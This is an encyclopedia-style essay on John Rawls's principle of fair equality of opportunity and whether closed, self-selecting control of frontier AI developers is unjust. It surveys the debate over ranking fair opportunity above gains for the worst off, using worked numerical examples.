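# Fair equality of opportunity and the positions that control advanced AI

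## Rawls's principles and the argument about who controls AI

Fair equality of opportunity is a principle of justice that the American philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). It requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same chance of attaining a position, whatever social class they come from. Rawls held that a society may not sacrifice this principle in order to raise the living standard of its poorest members.

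That ranking bears on frontier AI developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about these models, including what to build, how fast to build it, and when to release it. Business leaders in the industry often promise to share the proceeds, and Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, remarks that surprisingly many claim to support redistribution, including a universal basic income. Even if they kept that promise in full, it might still be unjust that hardly anyone outside a small, self-selected group ever had a chance to hold the positions that control the technology.

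### The two principles

Rawls arrived at his principles by asking what people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He called this imagined situation the original position. The people in it know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their class, their talents or their idea of a good life, so they cannot choose rules that favour themselves. They know that they want primary goods, which are useful whatever their aims: basic liberties, the powers that go with offices, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

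The final wording of the principles, which Pomona College's *The Argument for Rawls’s Principles* (2024) reproduces from the 1999 edition, comes to this:

1. Each person has an "equal right to the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that is compatible with the same system for everyone else.
2. Social and economic inequalities must be (a) "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", subject to fair saving for later generations, and (b) tied to offices and positions that are "open to all under conditions of fair equality of opportunity".

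Clause (a) is the difference principle. In a restatement of 2001 Rawls put the opportunity clause ahead of it, which matches their rank.

The clauses also cover different goods. According to *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, fair equality of opportunity covers the powers of office, while the difference principle covers income and wealth. Even a large payment therefore does not automatically compensate someone for being excluded from an office.

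Rawls meant his principles to apply to the basic structure of society, meaning the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, taken together. His examples include markets, property law and the family. He did not intend the principles to regulate every choice a person or club makes within that structure, and much of the dispute about AI companies depends on this limit.

*Self-Realization and the Priority of Fair Equality of Opportunity* (Taylor 2004) divides fair equality of opportunity into two components. The first is formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", which forbids arbitrary discrimination and monopolistic privilege, including barriers to entry in labour markets. The second is a fair chance to reach advantaged positions regardless of class or family background. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*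 shows why Rawls wanted both. A hereditary warrior class opens its ranks to anyone who passes a test of military skill, but only the children of the rich pass, because only they have had enough to eat. The poor have no real chance of becoming warriors, even though the positions are legally open to them.

Rawls held that a fair chance requires the state to maintain equal opportunities for education, through public schools or subsidies, and to prevent excessive accumulations of property and wealth. Taylor notes that Rawls would do the latter through inheritance taxes, gift taxes and limits on the right of bequest. The requirement therefore applies to conditions long before anyone is selected for a position. Even if a board chose its members by an impeccable contest, the process as a whole could still be unfair if only people with inherited money had been able to prepare for the contest.

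Interpretations differ on how much this demands. Under the 1999 text, people with the same talent and willingness should have the same prospects. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the 2001 text requires only that class of origin have no effect on a person's prospects. Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, thinks Rawls never meant equal chances for the equally gifted, only opportunities for everyone to develop their talents. On Freeman's reading, good schools might meet most of the requirement, and a complaint about who runs AI companies would have to rely more on the ban on privilege and discrimination.

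### Four readings of the second principle

An early version of the second principle said that inequalities should be to everyone's advantage and attached to positions open to all. Rawls noticed that each phrase has two natural senses. "Open to all" may mean legally open, or open under fair equality of opportunity. "To everyone's advantage" may mean that the inequalities are efficient, so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, or that they satisfy the difference principle. Combining the senses gives four systems.

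| | Positions legally open, filled on merit | Fair equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient distribution | Natural liberty | Liberal equality |
| Difference principle | Natural aristocracy | Democratic equality |

Rawls defended democratic equality. The rival view most useful for thinking about AI is natural aristocracy, which does as much as possible for the worst off and legally opens positions to everyone, but does nothing to even out social starting points. Taylor calls it "a kind of institutionalized noblesse oblige" and shows how reasonable it can look. Bringing disadvantaged students up to a high standard may cost a great deal, while the most advantaged students will earn the highest return on education spending. A government might therefore do more for the poor by spending its education money on the most advantaged and then taxing them heavily.

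The reasoning about students can be extended to AI founders, which would mean backing the people best placed to build the technology and then taxing the proceeds. This is an extrapolation, since neither Rawls nor Taylor discusses AI companies. It also makes some possible arrangements look better than they are. If the people who control a developer choose their own successors and outsiders cannot apply, the arrangement does not meet the standard of natural aristocracy either, because all four systems require at least legal openness.

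### Lexical priority

Rawls ranked his requirements in what he called lexical order, the way a dictionary orders words. Pomona College's notes give the example that "ABC" comes before "BBBCCC", however many Bs and Cs the longer string contains, because its first letter comes earlier in the alphabet. Applied to whole societies, Rawls's procedure first rules out any feasible arrangement that fails to secure the equal basic liberties, then any that fails fair equality of opportunity. From those that remain, it selects the one in which the worst-off group does best.

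Suppose a country can organise control of its AI developers in two ways, both of which give everyone the same basic liberties. In arrangement A, anyone can compete for the controlling seats, and equally able and willing people from rich and poor families have the same chance of winning one. The worst-off group has an income of 100. In arrangement B, a founding circle holds the seats and picks its own successors. The circle moves faster and pays more tax, and the worst-off group has an income of 160.

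The difference principle, taken alone, favours B, because the worst off have 160 in B and 100 in A. Fair equality of opportunity favours A, because B fails it. If fair equality of opportunity has lexical priority over the difference principle, A is better, and would be even if the worst off had 1,600 in B. An arrangement C with open seats and an income of 130 for the worst off would be better than A, because both satisfy fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle favours C.

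Suppose a weighted compromise instead adds a bonus of *k* points for open seats to the income of the worst off. A then scores 100 + *k* and B scores 160. With *k* = 50, B wins. With *k* = 70, A wins unless B can offer the worst off more than 170. Under any finite weight, a large enough income for the worst off outweighs open seats, whereas under lexical priority no income does.

The order also matters if the founding circle excludes no one by law. In a variant of B, anyone may apply and the best applicant wins, but only the children of the wealthy can acquire the training and contacts to compete. The worst off again have 160. A supporter of natural aristocracy would choose this variant over A, but a supporter of democratic equality would not.

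The rule has two qualifications. First, opportunity comes in degrees, and few real societies satisfy the requirement completely. Pomona College's version covers this case by forbidding a society to give up any amount of equal opportunity for any rise in the living standard of the worst-off class. Second, Rawls allowed one kind of exception, for an inequality of opportunity that improves the opportunities of those who have less. B could be just if closing the seats somehow widened the prospects of the people shut out of them, but not because 160 is a large number.

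### Closed seats and scarce seats

A position of control gives its holder the power to decide, or to choose those who decide, what a frontier AI developer builds, releases or withholds. There will never be many such positions, and most people cannot hold one, just as most people cannot be a judge or a head of government. This scarcity does not in itself violate fair equality of opportunity, which requires only fair access to the positions that exist. A position is closed, rather than just scarce, when people cannot fairly compete for it.

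Suppose a million people are equally able and equally keen to sit on a developer's board of ten, and 100,000 of them grew up in wealthy families. If class makes no difference, each person has 1 chance in 100,000. Those odds are low because seats are scarce, but they are the same for everyone. Suppose instead that nine of the ten seats go to people from wealthy families. Each person from a wealthy family then has 9 chances in 100,000, which is 81 times the 1 in 900,000 chance that everyone else has. Enlarging the board to a hundred and dividing the seats in the same proportion would improve everybody's odds tenfold but leave the ratio at 81.

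The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an autocracy in which anyone may apply to be autocrat and the fittest applicant gets the post. Such a society meets formal equality of opportunity, but it would still fail Rawls's first principle because its subjects lack equal political liberties. Opening a position to competition therefore does not show that anyone should have the power that comes with it.

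Scarcity can itself be open to objection, though. The same entry describes a society where nobody may practise law, cut hair or drive a taxi without a state licence, and the state issues very few. Officials award the licences with perfect fairness, but people without one can still object that the state has created a cartel and denied them the chance to offer their services. The state may reply that customers cannot judge such services for themselves, and if that is true, the restriction may be justified. If a government permitted only two AI developers for the sake of safety, then filled their boards through a fair competition, it would face the same objection and could attempt the same kind of reply.

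### The argument in four premises

With these notions the argument against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a small, self-selected group has four premises:

1. Fair equality of opportunity outranks gains to the worst off.
2. Positions of control over frontier AI fall under it.
3. Those positions are not fairly open.
4. No stronger claim overrides it.

If all four are true, closed control of frontier AI is unjust however generously the people in control share the benefits.

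Premise 1 matters only if closed control makes the worst off better off. Someone who doubts this can condemn closed control under the difference principle alone, without ranking Rawls's principles. The argument is therefore meant for people who accept that the worst off would benefit. Its weak point is that Rawls said little to defend the ranking and later became unsure of it. Premise 3 is mainly a factual claim about how a few companies came to have their current leaders.

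Premise 4 leaves room for two kinds of claims. The first kind comes from within Rawls's theory, which ranks the basic liberties above opportunity. An appeal to freedom of association, or to protecting people's lives and physical safety from a dangerous technology, could therefore in principle defeat the argument, while an appeal to prosperity could not. The second kind comes from Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, under which holdings are just if people acquired them justly and transferred them freely, whatever pattern of distribution results.

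The closest existing work bears on premise 2. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel, a researcher at the AI developer DeepMind, argues that the basic structure is a composite of "sociotechnical systems", in which people and technology work together, and that AI increasingly shapes it. Courts use algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending, welfare offices to decide who is eligible, and lenders to grant loans. Gabriel argues that principles of justice apply to such systems because they affect both whether background conditions stay fair over time and, profoundly, people's life chances.

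Gabriel applies fair equality of opportunity to how AI systems distribute chances among citizens, not to who may run the companies that build them. Gabriel comes closest to the second question in remarking, building on the social scientist Langdon Winner, that without a right to be consulted about technologies of great impact, citizens would cede too much control over the future to private actors. This argument rests on citizens' standing as free and equal, and a company could honour a right to consultation while keeping all its positions closed.

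Including AI systems in the basic structure does not by itself include the firms behind them. In *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, Westerstrand (2025) argues that providers of influential digital technology also belong to the basic structure. The opposing view, which Westerstrand attributes to Singer (2015), is that corporations stay outside it and the state regulates them. Singer's position does not clearly refute premise 2, since Rawls counted the organisation of the economy as part of the basic structure, and a state that sets the rules for companies also sets the terms on which people come to control those companies. Westerstrand also cites a passage in which Rawls warns that individually fair transactions can add up to an oligopoly that maintains "unjustified inequalities and restrictions on fair opportunity". This passage is probably the best textual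 support for applying the opportunity clause to concentrated industries, but the remedies Westerstrand proposes concern how firms behave: reducing bias, training staff and consulting citizens.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to use fair equality of opportunity to argue about who should control AI developers. Writers on AI have mostly used the principle to judge algorithms that select people, as in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021). *Agentic Inequality* (2025) includes a Rawlsian case for giving every citizen access to capable AI agents, but that case concerns who can use the technology. Furendal addresses control and considers four reasons for collective ownership of AI, but an equal chance to hold the controlling positions is not one of them. The four are compensation for the data that companies took from a common stock, the protection of welfare institutions,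 democratic control over the technology, and the defence of democracy against concentrated wealth.

*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) applies fair equality of opportunity chiefly to recruitment, performance evaluation and access to education. It places inequalities such as "acquiring a position of power" under the difference principle, which requires them to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This in effect puts the positions that control advanced AI under the difference principle. If control of an AI developer is only an inequality of that kind, arrangement B is just, because the worst off have 160. If it is an office in Rawls's sense, B is unjust.

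## Why Rawls ranks fair opportunity above gains for the worst off

Arrangement B closes the seats but gives the worst off an income of 160, against 100 with open seats. Even if control of an AI developer is an office in Rawls's sense, this arrangement is unjust only if fair equality of opportunity outranks the difference principle. Rawls gave several arguments for putting the basic liberties first but only one short passage for putting opportunity above income, and Taylor calls this one of the most puzzling gaps in Rawls's work. Philosophers who have tried to fill the gap disagree about whether the ranking has a good defence.

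### Rawls's own passage

Rawls began the passage by conceding that a society might improve everyone's situation, including that of the worst off, by attaching powers and benefits to positions that exclude certain groups. Those positions might still attract superior talent and encourage better performance. Elsewhere in *A Theory of Justice* he mentioned, without endorsing it, the claim of Edmund Burke and G. W. F. Hegel that the public good requires a governing class with hereditary features. Arrangement B resembles such a class, except that members of the circle choose their successors instead of passing their positions to their children.

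Rawls nevertheless held that people outside such a circle would be right to feel unjustly treated, even though they benefited from the efforts of those inside. They would miss out on the external rewards of office, such as wealth and privilege, and on the self-realization that comes from "a skillful and devoted exercise of social duties", which he counted among the main forms of human good.

The state can make up for the external rewards by taxing the circle's income and giving the money to outsiders, but no transfer can give them the experience of doing the work. Rawls added that efficiency was not the main reason for requiring open positions, and Shiffrin (2004) explains why it could not be the main reason in *Race, Labor, and the Fair Equality of Opportunity Principle*. If open competition served only to put the most productive person in each job, the difference principle would already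 require it, because productive workers raise the income of the worst off. A separate principle would be redundant, and ranking it above the difference principle would make no sense.

However, the passage does not fully justify lexical priority. Even if money cannot buy a good, a large enough sum may matter more to someone than that good does. Lexical priority requires that no sum ever matters more. Rawls stated this as a conviction, without arguing for it.

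### Self-realization through work

Taylor builds the missing argument on the model of Rawls's case for liberty. Rawls ranked the basic liberties above income because they protect a higher interest, namely people's interest in shaping and revising all their other aims. Taylor looks for an interest that could do the same for opportunity, and finds it in the self-realization that Rawls's passage mentions. The argument has four steps:

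1. People have a deep interest in developing and using their abilities.
2. Once people have met their basic needs, no increase in consumption can make up for frustrating that interest.
3. Jobs and offices are by far the most important places to satisfy it.
4. Fair access to jobs and offices therefore ranks above income and wealth.

Step 1 comes from Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, which holds that people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as their skill grows or the task becomes more complex. Learning also gets harder as skill rises, so people stop improving at one activity when further progress would take time from another that they prefer. Rawls thought institutions must make a large place for this enjoyment of developed abilities, because otherwise people would find their way of life "dull and empty".

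Taylor argues that Rawls often put moral premises in factual language, as when he described human beings as free and equal by nature, and that the Aristotelian Principle is probably another such premise. This is a reply to the objection that a fact about what people enjoy creates no political duty, just as people's innate tendency to violence gives the state no duty to protect feuds.

Taylor acknowledges that step 2 goes beyond anything Rawls wrote. It rests on the claim that ever greater consumption itself becomes a tiresome routine, and on Rawls's description of the people in the original position as caring very little for gains above a satisfactory minimum. This is the weakest step, because someone who cares very little about more income still cares a little, so a big enough increase might outweigh a small loss of opportunity.

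Step 3 uses the idea of a social union, which Rawls took from the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt. Nobody has time to develop every talent, so people specialise and enjoy one another's excellence in a shared activity. Rawls's example is an orchestra, whose members each master an instrument or two and together make music that none could make alone. Friendships, churches and chess clubs are social unions too, but fair equality of opportunity does not govern who may join them. Taylor's explanation is that jobs in governments, universities and companies take up most of their holders' time and energy and provide their living, so the skills those jobs require become a central concern in their lives.

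The philosopher Richard Arneson objected in a 1999 article that satisfying and responsible work matters a great deal to some people, while others care much more about different goods. Favouring work therefore seems to conflict with Rawls's aim of not favouring one idea of the good life over another. Taylor answers that self-realization is part of autonomy, which Rawls's theory already assumes. Acquiring a skill means overcoming weakness of will, short-sightedness and fear of failure, much as sensible planning means controlling stray desires. Taylor also compares Rawls's order of right, liberty and opportunity to Immanuel Kant's ranking of maxims of morality above maxims of prudence, and prudence above skill.

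This answer doesn't seem to show that society must give special protection to access to jobs. If autonomy consists in self-discipline, people can also exercise it outside their jobs. Someone who takes an undemanding job with short hours to master the cello at home needs as much self-discipline as a rising executive.

Taylor also limits when the priority of opportunity applies. Rawls wrote that people pursue skill for its own sake once they have satisfied their "urgent and pressing wants", and nobody can train well while cold or hungry. A society may therefore relax fair equality of opportunity if it must do so to become rich enough for people to pursue skill. On this reading, a very poor society may accept any inequality that benefits everyone, including inequalities of liberty or opportunity. As the society develops, the priority of liberty takes effect first and the priority of opportunity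 later.

### Objections to relying on work

The legal scholar Larry Alexander complained in 1985 that the priority makes a fetish of people's status as producers. Arneson wrote that job satisfaction and responsibility are not plausibly goals that society should pursue "no matter what the social cost". He also makes two points that bear on Taylor's argument in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality of opportunity. Free time and income also help people realize themselves, so the value of self-realization does not make jobs especially important. And even if consumption is the lesser good, a great deal of it may outweigh a small amount of self-realization.

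Shiffrin answers the complaint that people value work differently by noting that some people would also rather have money than civil liberties, yet Rawls did not rank the liberties lower for that reason. The people in the original position do not know what they will value, so they protect opportunities that let anyone form, pursue and change their aims. This answers the charge that Rawls's ranking favours one way of life, but not Arneson's other points, because extra income also widens the range of aims a person can pursue.

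In *Taking Self-Realization Seriously*, Loi (2013) starts from Taylor's premises but reaches a different conclusion. Loi considers two accounts of what makes work fulfilling.

On one account, more complex work is more fulfilling. Fair equality of opportunity then distributes fulfilment badly, because it gives equal chances only to the equally talented and leaves the simplest jobs to the least talented. Extra income cannot compensate them because, by step 2, income never makes up for lost self-realization. Justice would instead require society to make the worst jobs as complex as it can. A hospital, for example, might merge the work of nurses and nursing assistants so that nobody did only the simple tasks. This is the difference principle applied to the content of jobs, and it makes fair equality of opportunity redundant. A defender could say that less talented people either cannot do complex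 work or freely choose to avoid it. Loi replies that a society can spend more on teaching them and can decide how much complexity its jobs require.

On the other account, work is fulfilling only if the worker values that kind of activity. Loi imagines a population in which half the people value only medical work and half value only legal work, while 60% of the jobs are medical and 40% are legal. Even if competition is fair, a tenth of the population will want legal work but end up in medicine. To avoid this, society would have to match jobs to existing desires. Rawls rejected that kind of justice because it depends on what people happen to want.

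Loi concludes that the difference principle serves self-realization better than fair equality of opportunity does. Someone with a dull, well-paid job can buy lessons, instruments or canvases. Someone who gives up a marketable career for an unmarketable passion needs the highest possible minimum income and, if the theory counts leisure as a good, free time. In arrangement B the worst off would have 60 more to spend on whatever fulfils them. Loi claims to have refuted only this defence of the priority, not the priority itself.

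The objection is serious, and the best reply may lie in Rawls's phrase "social duties". A person can practise a skill at home, but can only carry responsibility for other people by holding a position that confers it. Responsibility is therefore harder to buy with income than skill is. But few people in any society hold very responsible positions, so a defence based on responsibility protects something most people will never have.

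### The standing of equal citizens

According to Samuel Freeman, Rawls gives three main arguments for fair equality of opportunity: the Aristotelian Principle, the claim that the difference principle makes no sense without fair equality of opportunity, and the ideal of free and equal citizens. Lindblom (2018), in *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity*, sets aside the Aristotelian Principle, partly because Rawls later wanted his theory to avoid contested views about the good life, and makes equal citizenship the central argument.

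Rawls held that citizens have two moral powers. They can act on fair terms of cooperation, and they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Everyone who has these powers to at least the minimum degree needed for cooperation is an equal citizen, and greater talent brings no higher standing. Rawls contrasted the citizen with the slave, whom he called "socially dead". Others may care about a slave's welfare, but they do not recognise the slave as someone who can make claims on them.

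Generosity is not enough to make people equals. A slave remains unequal to his master even if the master feeds him well. Lindblom argues that natural aristocracy, which helps the poor but leaves social privilege in place, would bring the spirit of noblesse oblige into a theory meant for a democracy. To relate to one another as equals, citizens need institutions that let them develop their abilities and give them a fair opportunity to use them.

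The idea of equal standing also helps us decide which exclusions matter. If people with small toes were poorer than others, this would not by itself be unjust, because nobody's standing depends on toe size, whereas skin colour has often affected standing. Lindblom holds that Jackie Robinson's entry into major league baseball was a gain for justice, even if it did nothing for the incomes of the poorest Americans.

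Taylor sketches a similar defence without adopting it. Class privilege looks more like a product of human action than differences in talent do, so a person might find it more degrading to depend on a privileged class than on able and ambitious people. Under the difference principle, everyone depends on able and ambitious people to some extent.

Arneson replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the argument assumes what it should prove. If a society had good reasons to drop or downgrade fair equality of opportunity, free and equal people could accept this without losing their status. A supporter of arrangement B could add that B gives everyone equal consideration and takes particular care of those at the bottom, who have the most to lose from A. Arneson compares a talented white woman, whose employer denies her a promotion because of her race and sex, with an untalented person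 who is much poorer. If tolerating such employers raised the income of the poorest, the untalented person would seem to have the stronger claim.

Shiffrin describes a case in which some racist workers would be more productive if the law let them refuse to serve people of another race, and the government would pay the extra proceeds to the people they refused. The victims would end up with more money, but Shiffrin finds it unthinkable to permit the discrimination on that basis. Anyone who agrees already accepts, without relying on Rawls's ranking, that free and equal people may refuse a profitable exclusion because of what it does to their status. Lindblom similarly argues that a theory concerned only with benefits to the worse off has no objection to universities' past restrictions on admitting Jewish students if those restrictions happened to benefit the worse off.

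These cases make it plausible that equal status should not be traded for other gains. But they involve contempt for a group, and the argument is harder to extend to exclusions that express no contempt. Founders who prefer people they know, for example, do not obviously insult everyone else. Class privilege is probably an intermediate case, since a society can shut out the children of the poor without anyone intending it.

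### Fair process and fair results

Another argument concerns what makes a distribution of income fair. If people place a series of fair bets, the final distribution of their money is fair whatever it is, because there is no separate standard for who should have ended up with what. Rawls called this pure procedural justice and wanted the economy to work the same way. Society sets up fair background conditions, people make their choices, and nobody has to check each person's share against a list of needs or merits. He wrote that unless fair equality of opportunity holds, distributive justice cannot be "left to take care of itself".

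Lindblom uses this to explain how the two parts of Rawls's second principle fit together. Without fair opportunity, citizens would have a valid complaint against the results because they did not have equal prospects in deciding how to live. B's income of 160 comes from a process that was unfair from the start, and raising that income to 200 would not make the process fairer. On this account, fair opportunity has a kind of priority that does not depend on how much anyone enjoys holding office.

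Cheng (2020), in *Elements of Equality*, similarly reads Rawls as wanting to regulate society by a fair procedure rather than remove every effect of luck. Cheng also notes Rawls's concession that society can carry out fair equality of opportunity "only imperfectly" as long as the family exists, because families differ in how well they prepare and encourage their children. Rawls was unwilling to abolish the family, and thought people would mind the remaining inequality less if differences in fortune worked to everyone's advantage.

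This concession makes the priority harder to defend. If shared benefits can reconcile people to the advantages that families confer, a supporter of B can ask why they cannot also reconcile people to closed boards. One answer is that Rawls asked people to accept an inequality that society could not eliminate while keeping the family, whereas a change in a company's rules could open its board to outside candidates with little loss.

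But the argument from procedure appeals to fewer people than the argument from equal standing. Arneson thinks we should judge justice by how well people's lives go, giving extra weight to those whose lives go worse, so he doesn't need a procedure to establish that the results are just. People who accept his view will see unfair opportunity as one of many causes of bad results. The argument from procedure mainly shows that Rawls's ranking fits the rest of his theory.

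### The case for a higher rank

Most critics think Rawls ranked fair opportunity too high. Shiffrin thinks he ranked it too low, and that it belongs on a par with the basic liberties. Rawls argues for the priority of liberty on the ground that, past a certain level of wealth, people would prefer secure freedom to further income. This compares liberty only with money, so it doesn't show whether liberty should also outrank a fair chance at work and office, which are not just sources of money.

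Shiffrin gives several reasons for treating work differently from income. Work takes up much of a person's life, and the person may endorse or despise its purposes. People contribute to social cooperation through work, which can mark them as equals. Workplaces also bring together people who would not meet in their families, churches or neighbourhoods. These reasons don't depend on the claim that work is the main place for self-realization, so Shiffrin's argument avoids some of the problems with Taylor's.

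Competition also matters, because an advantage for one job candidate directly reduces the others' chances, whereas one person's freedom from arbitrary arrest does not usually reduce another's. Political campaigns are competitive in the same way, so Rawls guaranteed the fair value of the political liberties, meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly equal chances of influence whatever their wealth. Shiffrin thinks the same reasoning applies to jobs. Shiffrin replies to the objection that opportunity is hard to measure by saying that anyone can check whether school districts receive equal funding, and that legislatures could enforce the principle if courts could not.

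Ranking fair opportunity equally with the basic liberties would make a practical difference to the argument about AI. Under Rawls's own order, a valid appeal to freedom of association would defeat the demand for open positions. If the two ranked equally, a society would have to balance them, and either might take priority. However, most of Shiffrin's reasons for the higher rank concern ordinary employment, and only the point about competition clearly applies to the few positions that control advanced AI.

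### Rawls's doubts and weaker versions of the priority

Alexander also warned that the priority would turn fair equality of opportunity into a "black hole" for resources. Equalising the chances of children from different homes is very expensive, and some inequality always remains. Arneson argued that, beyond protecting the basic liberties, society could not spend anything on the worst off as long as the same money could improve opportunity "even by the tiniest fraction". If talented children of the upper middle class had slightly worse prospects than equally talented children of the very rich, society would have to fix this before it helped the poor.

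Lindblom finds the example strange because, if that gap were the only one left, talented poor children would already have better prospects than the upper middle class. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't answer the worry about cost. A better answer uses the philosopher Thomas Pogge's distinction between design priority and implementation priority. Design priority means that a fully just society satisfies fair equality of opportunity before it maximises the income of the worst off. Implementation priority means that a government must achieve fair equality of opportunity before it spends anything on the poor. Lindblom accepts only design priority. On this view, a government should help the poorest first if they are very badly off and the shortfall in opportunity is minor, though it may not call the result fully just.

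Rawls came to doubt the ranking. According to Stanford's annotated reading list *Fair Equality of Opportunity*, Alexander argued that Rawls saw the principle as a way of making the least advantaged as well off as possible, in which case it should not outrank the difference principle. Taylor notes that the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* omits a passage that Alexander had criticised for implying that the two principles never conflict. In a footnote apparently written in the early 1990s and published in the 2001 restatement, Rawls reported that some people thought the priority too strong and preferred a weaker priority or a weaker principle. He wrote, "At present I do not know what is best here".

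The footnote means that nobody can defend the first premise of the argument about AI just by citing Rawls. It does not mean that he gave up the principle. He was unsure how much weight fair opportunity should have, and even a weaker version could condemn some closed seats. The result for arrangements A and B depends on the version:

| Version of the priority | Rule | A (open, 100) or B (closed, 160)? |
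|---|---|---|
| Strict | No income gain can outweigh fair opportunity | A, whatever income B offers |
| Weighted | Open seats count as much as *k* units of income for the worst off | A if *k* is above 60, B if *k* is below 60 |
| Threshold | Strict priority applies once the worst off can reach an income of *T* with open seats | A if *T* is 100 or less, B if *T* is higher |

If B offered 1,600, the weighted verdict would flip at 1,500 instead of 60. Rawls's theory doesn't fix the value of *k*, so people who agree that open seats matter could disagree about B indefinitely.

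The weight also depends on how one measures gains. Arneson's preferred view counts an increase for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A simple model takes the natural logarithm of income, so that equal percentage gains count equally. Moving from 100 to 160 is then worth 0.47, while moving from 1,000 to 1,060 in a richer society is worth only 0.06. If open seats have a weight of 0.1 in both societies, the poor one should choose B and the rich one should choose A. A weighted view can therefore come close to a threshold view without setting a threshold.

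The threshold version follows Taylor's reading, on which the priority can be relaxed only when necessary. If *T* is 120, A leaves the worst off below it, but arrangement C, with open seats and an income of 130, does not, so closing the seats is unnecessary and B remains unjust. If *T* is 140, only B reaches it, and a society could keep the seats closed until it could reach 140 with open ones.

The threshold concerns urgent needs such as food and shelter, so it probably does not help defend closed seats on AI boards in a country as rich as the United States. Taylor wrote in 2004 that the United States had failed to provide a satisfactory social minimum, but the country already had the resources and failed to distribute them. It would be hard to show that Americans must keep those seats closed to become rich enough to feed and house everyone.

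### A test on forty seats

Applying these philosophers' arguments to positions of control is again an extrapolation. Imagine a country whose frontier AI developers have 40 such positions, and a million people who are equally able and willing to hold one. For simplicity, assume they all belong to the worst-off group and would receive the extra 60 in B. If the positions are open, each person has a 1 in 25,000 chance of holding one. Under either arrangement, 999,960 of them will never hold one.

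The argument from self-realization looks weak here. If a seat's value could be expressed as income, the seat would have to be worth 1.5 million units (60 × 25,000) for a 1-in-25,000 chance at it to match a certain gain of 60. Taylor would reject this calculation on the grounds that no income makes up for lost self-realization. But an outsider who cannot compete for these 40 seats can still compete for millions of other jobs, many of them demanding, and so loses only one unlikely route to self-realization among many. If some of the extra 60 buys training or free time, self-realization itself may favour B, as Loi's argument suggests.

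A defender could reply that no other job gives a person so much influence over a technology that affects everyone. This is probably true, but the reply is about having power rather than enjoying skilled work, and the Aristotelian Principle gives no special reason to protect access to power.

Weighted versions depend on how open positions are measured. If the country has 10 million advantaged positions and all count equally, closing 40 reduces open positions by 0.0004%. If *k* now stands for the value of keeping every advantaged position open, it would have to exceed 15 million for A to win. If positions are instead weighted by their power, and the 40 seats hold a quarter of the total, *k* only has to exceed 240. So a weighted view gives almost no guidance on closed AI boards until someone decides whether to count positions equally or weight them by power.

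The argument from fair process depends on similar facts. Forty unfair appointments out of 10 million would hardly affect the distribution of income if the people appointed ran ordinary firms. But if they decided which jobs machines would take over, or who could buy access to the best models and at what price, the unfair appointments would affect the shares of people who never wanted one of these positions.

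Equal standing does not depend in this way on the odds of getting a position. If a constitution barred members of one religion from the presidency, the rule would change very few careers, but every member of that religion could complain that it made them lesser citizens. Baseball teams also had few places, and Lindblom's judgement about Jackie Robinson does not depend on how many Black players had a realistic chance of filling one.

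A founding circle differs from that constitution because it excludes nearly everyone and so does not mark out any particular group as inferior. Lindblom discusses another of Arneson's examples, a small communal business that hires only gay people, and sees no case against it in a society where everyone's equal standing is secure. It would be troubling, though, if everyone hired only people like themselves. By the same standard, a few friends who start an ordinary company and hire their friends probably wrong no one.

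The complaint against closed control of AI is stronger if only people from rich families have a real chance of joining the group in control, because Rawls's principle concerns class origin. It is also stronger if the group makes decisions that outsiders must live with and cannot challenge. Outsiders then depend on the goodwill of a group they can neither join nor remove, much as the poor would in a natural aristocracy. This version of the argument relies less on the number of positions than on the kind of power they carry and whether that power is public or private.

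## When unequal opportunity can be justified by wider opportunity

Someone can accept the strict version of Rawls's ranking and still try to defend arrangement B, with its closed seats. The second priority rule in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) allows an inequality of opportunity if it enhances "the opportunities of those with the lesser opportunity". A defender of closed AI boards who relies on this exception has to show that outsiders get better chances in life because the boards are closed.

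### What the exception allows

Unlike the difference principle, this exception concerns the people whose opportunities the inequality reduces, whether or not they are poor, and giving them extra income does not satisfy it.

Suppose that under arrangement A, which has open seats, 200 of every 1,000 talented and willing people from poor families reach an advantaged position of some kind. Arrangement B passes the test if it raises that number to 300, even if the worst off gain no income. It fails if the number stays at 200, however much their income rises.

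B should be compared with what would happen if society opened the seats, not with the past. If the figure rises from 200 to 300 under B but would have risen to 320 with open seats, B fails. Rawls also wrote that the comparison should hold "in the long run", so a brief fall in opportunity while a society reforms its institutions does not justify leaving them as they are.

### Burke, Hegel and the governing class

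Rawls came to the exception through a remark by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes thought that Europe could build up so much capital before the First World War only because income went to rich people who preferred investing to spending, and that this steadily raised everyone's living standards. Rawls observed that the inequalities Keynes described also violated fair equality of opportunity, and asked what could excuse the violation.

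Rawls discussed Burke and Hegel's case for a hereditary governing class. In their view, its members learn their society's constitutional traditions from childhood, and their secure position moderates their ambitions. Without such a class, they thought, the stakes of politics become too high, and people without culture or conviction fight over the state for narrow ends. Burke believed the great families had political wisdom that benefited every generation. Hegel defended primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits the estate, because it kept landowners independent of the state and of the quest for profit.

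Rawls replied that a benefit to everyone, including the least favoured, is not enough. Defenders of the governing class must also claim that removing its privileges would disrupt society and the economy so badly that the disadvantaged would have even fewer opportunities. Rawls declined to judge whether that claim is true, because he thought the question lay outside the theory of justice. He admitted that such arguments can look "self-serving and hypocritical", but said that they have the right form. Even a successful argument would show only that the conditions for full justice do not yet exist, and would excuse the privileges only until they do.

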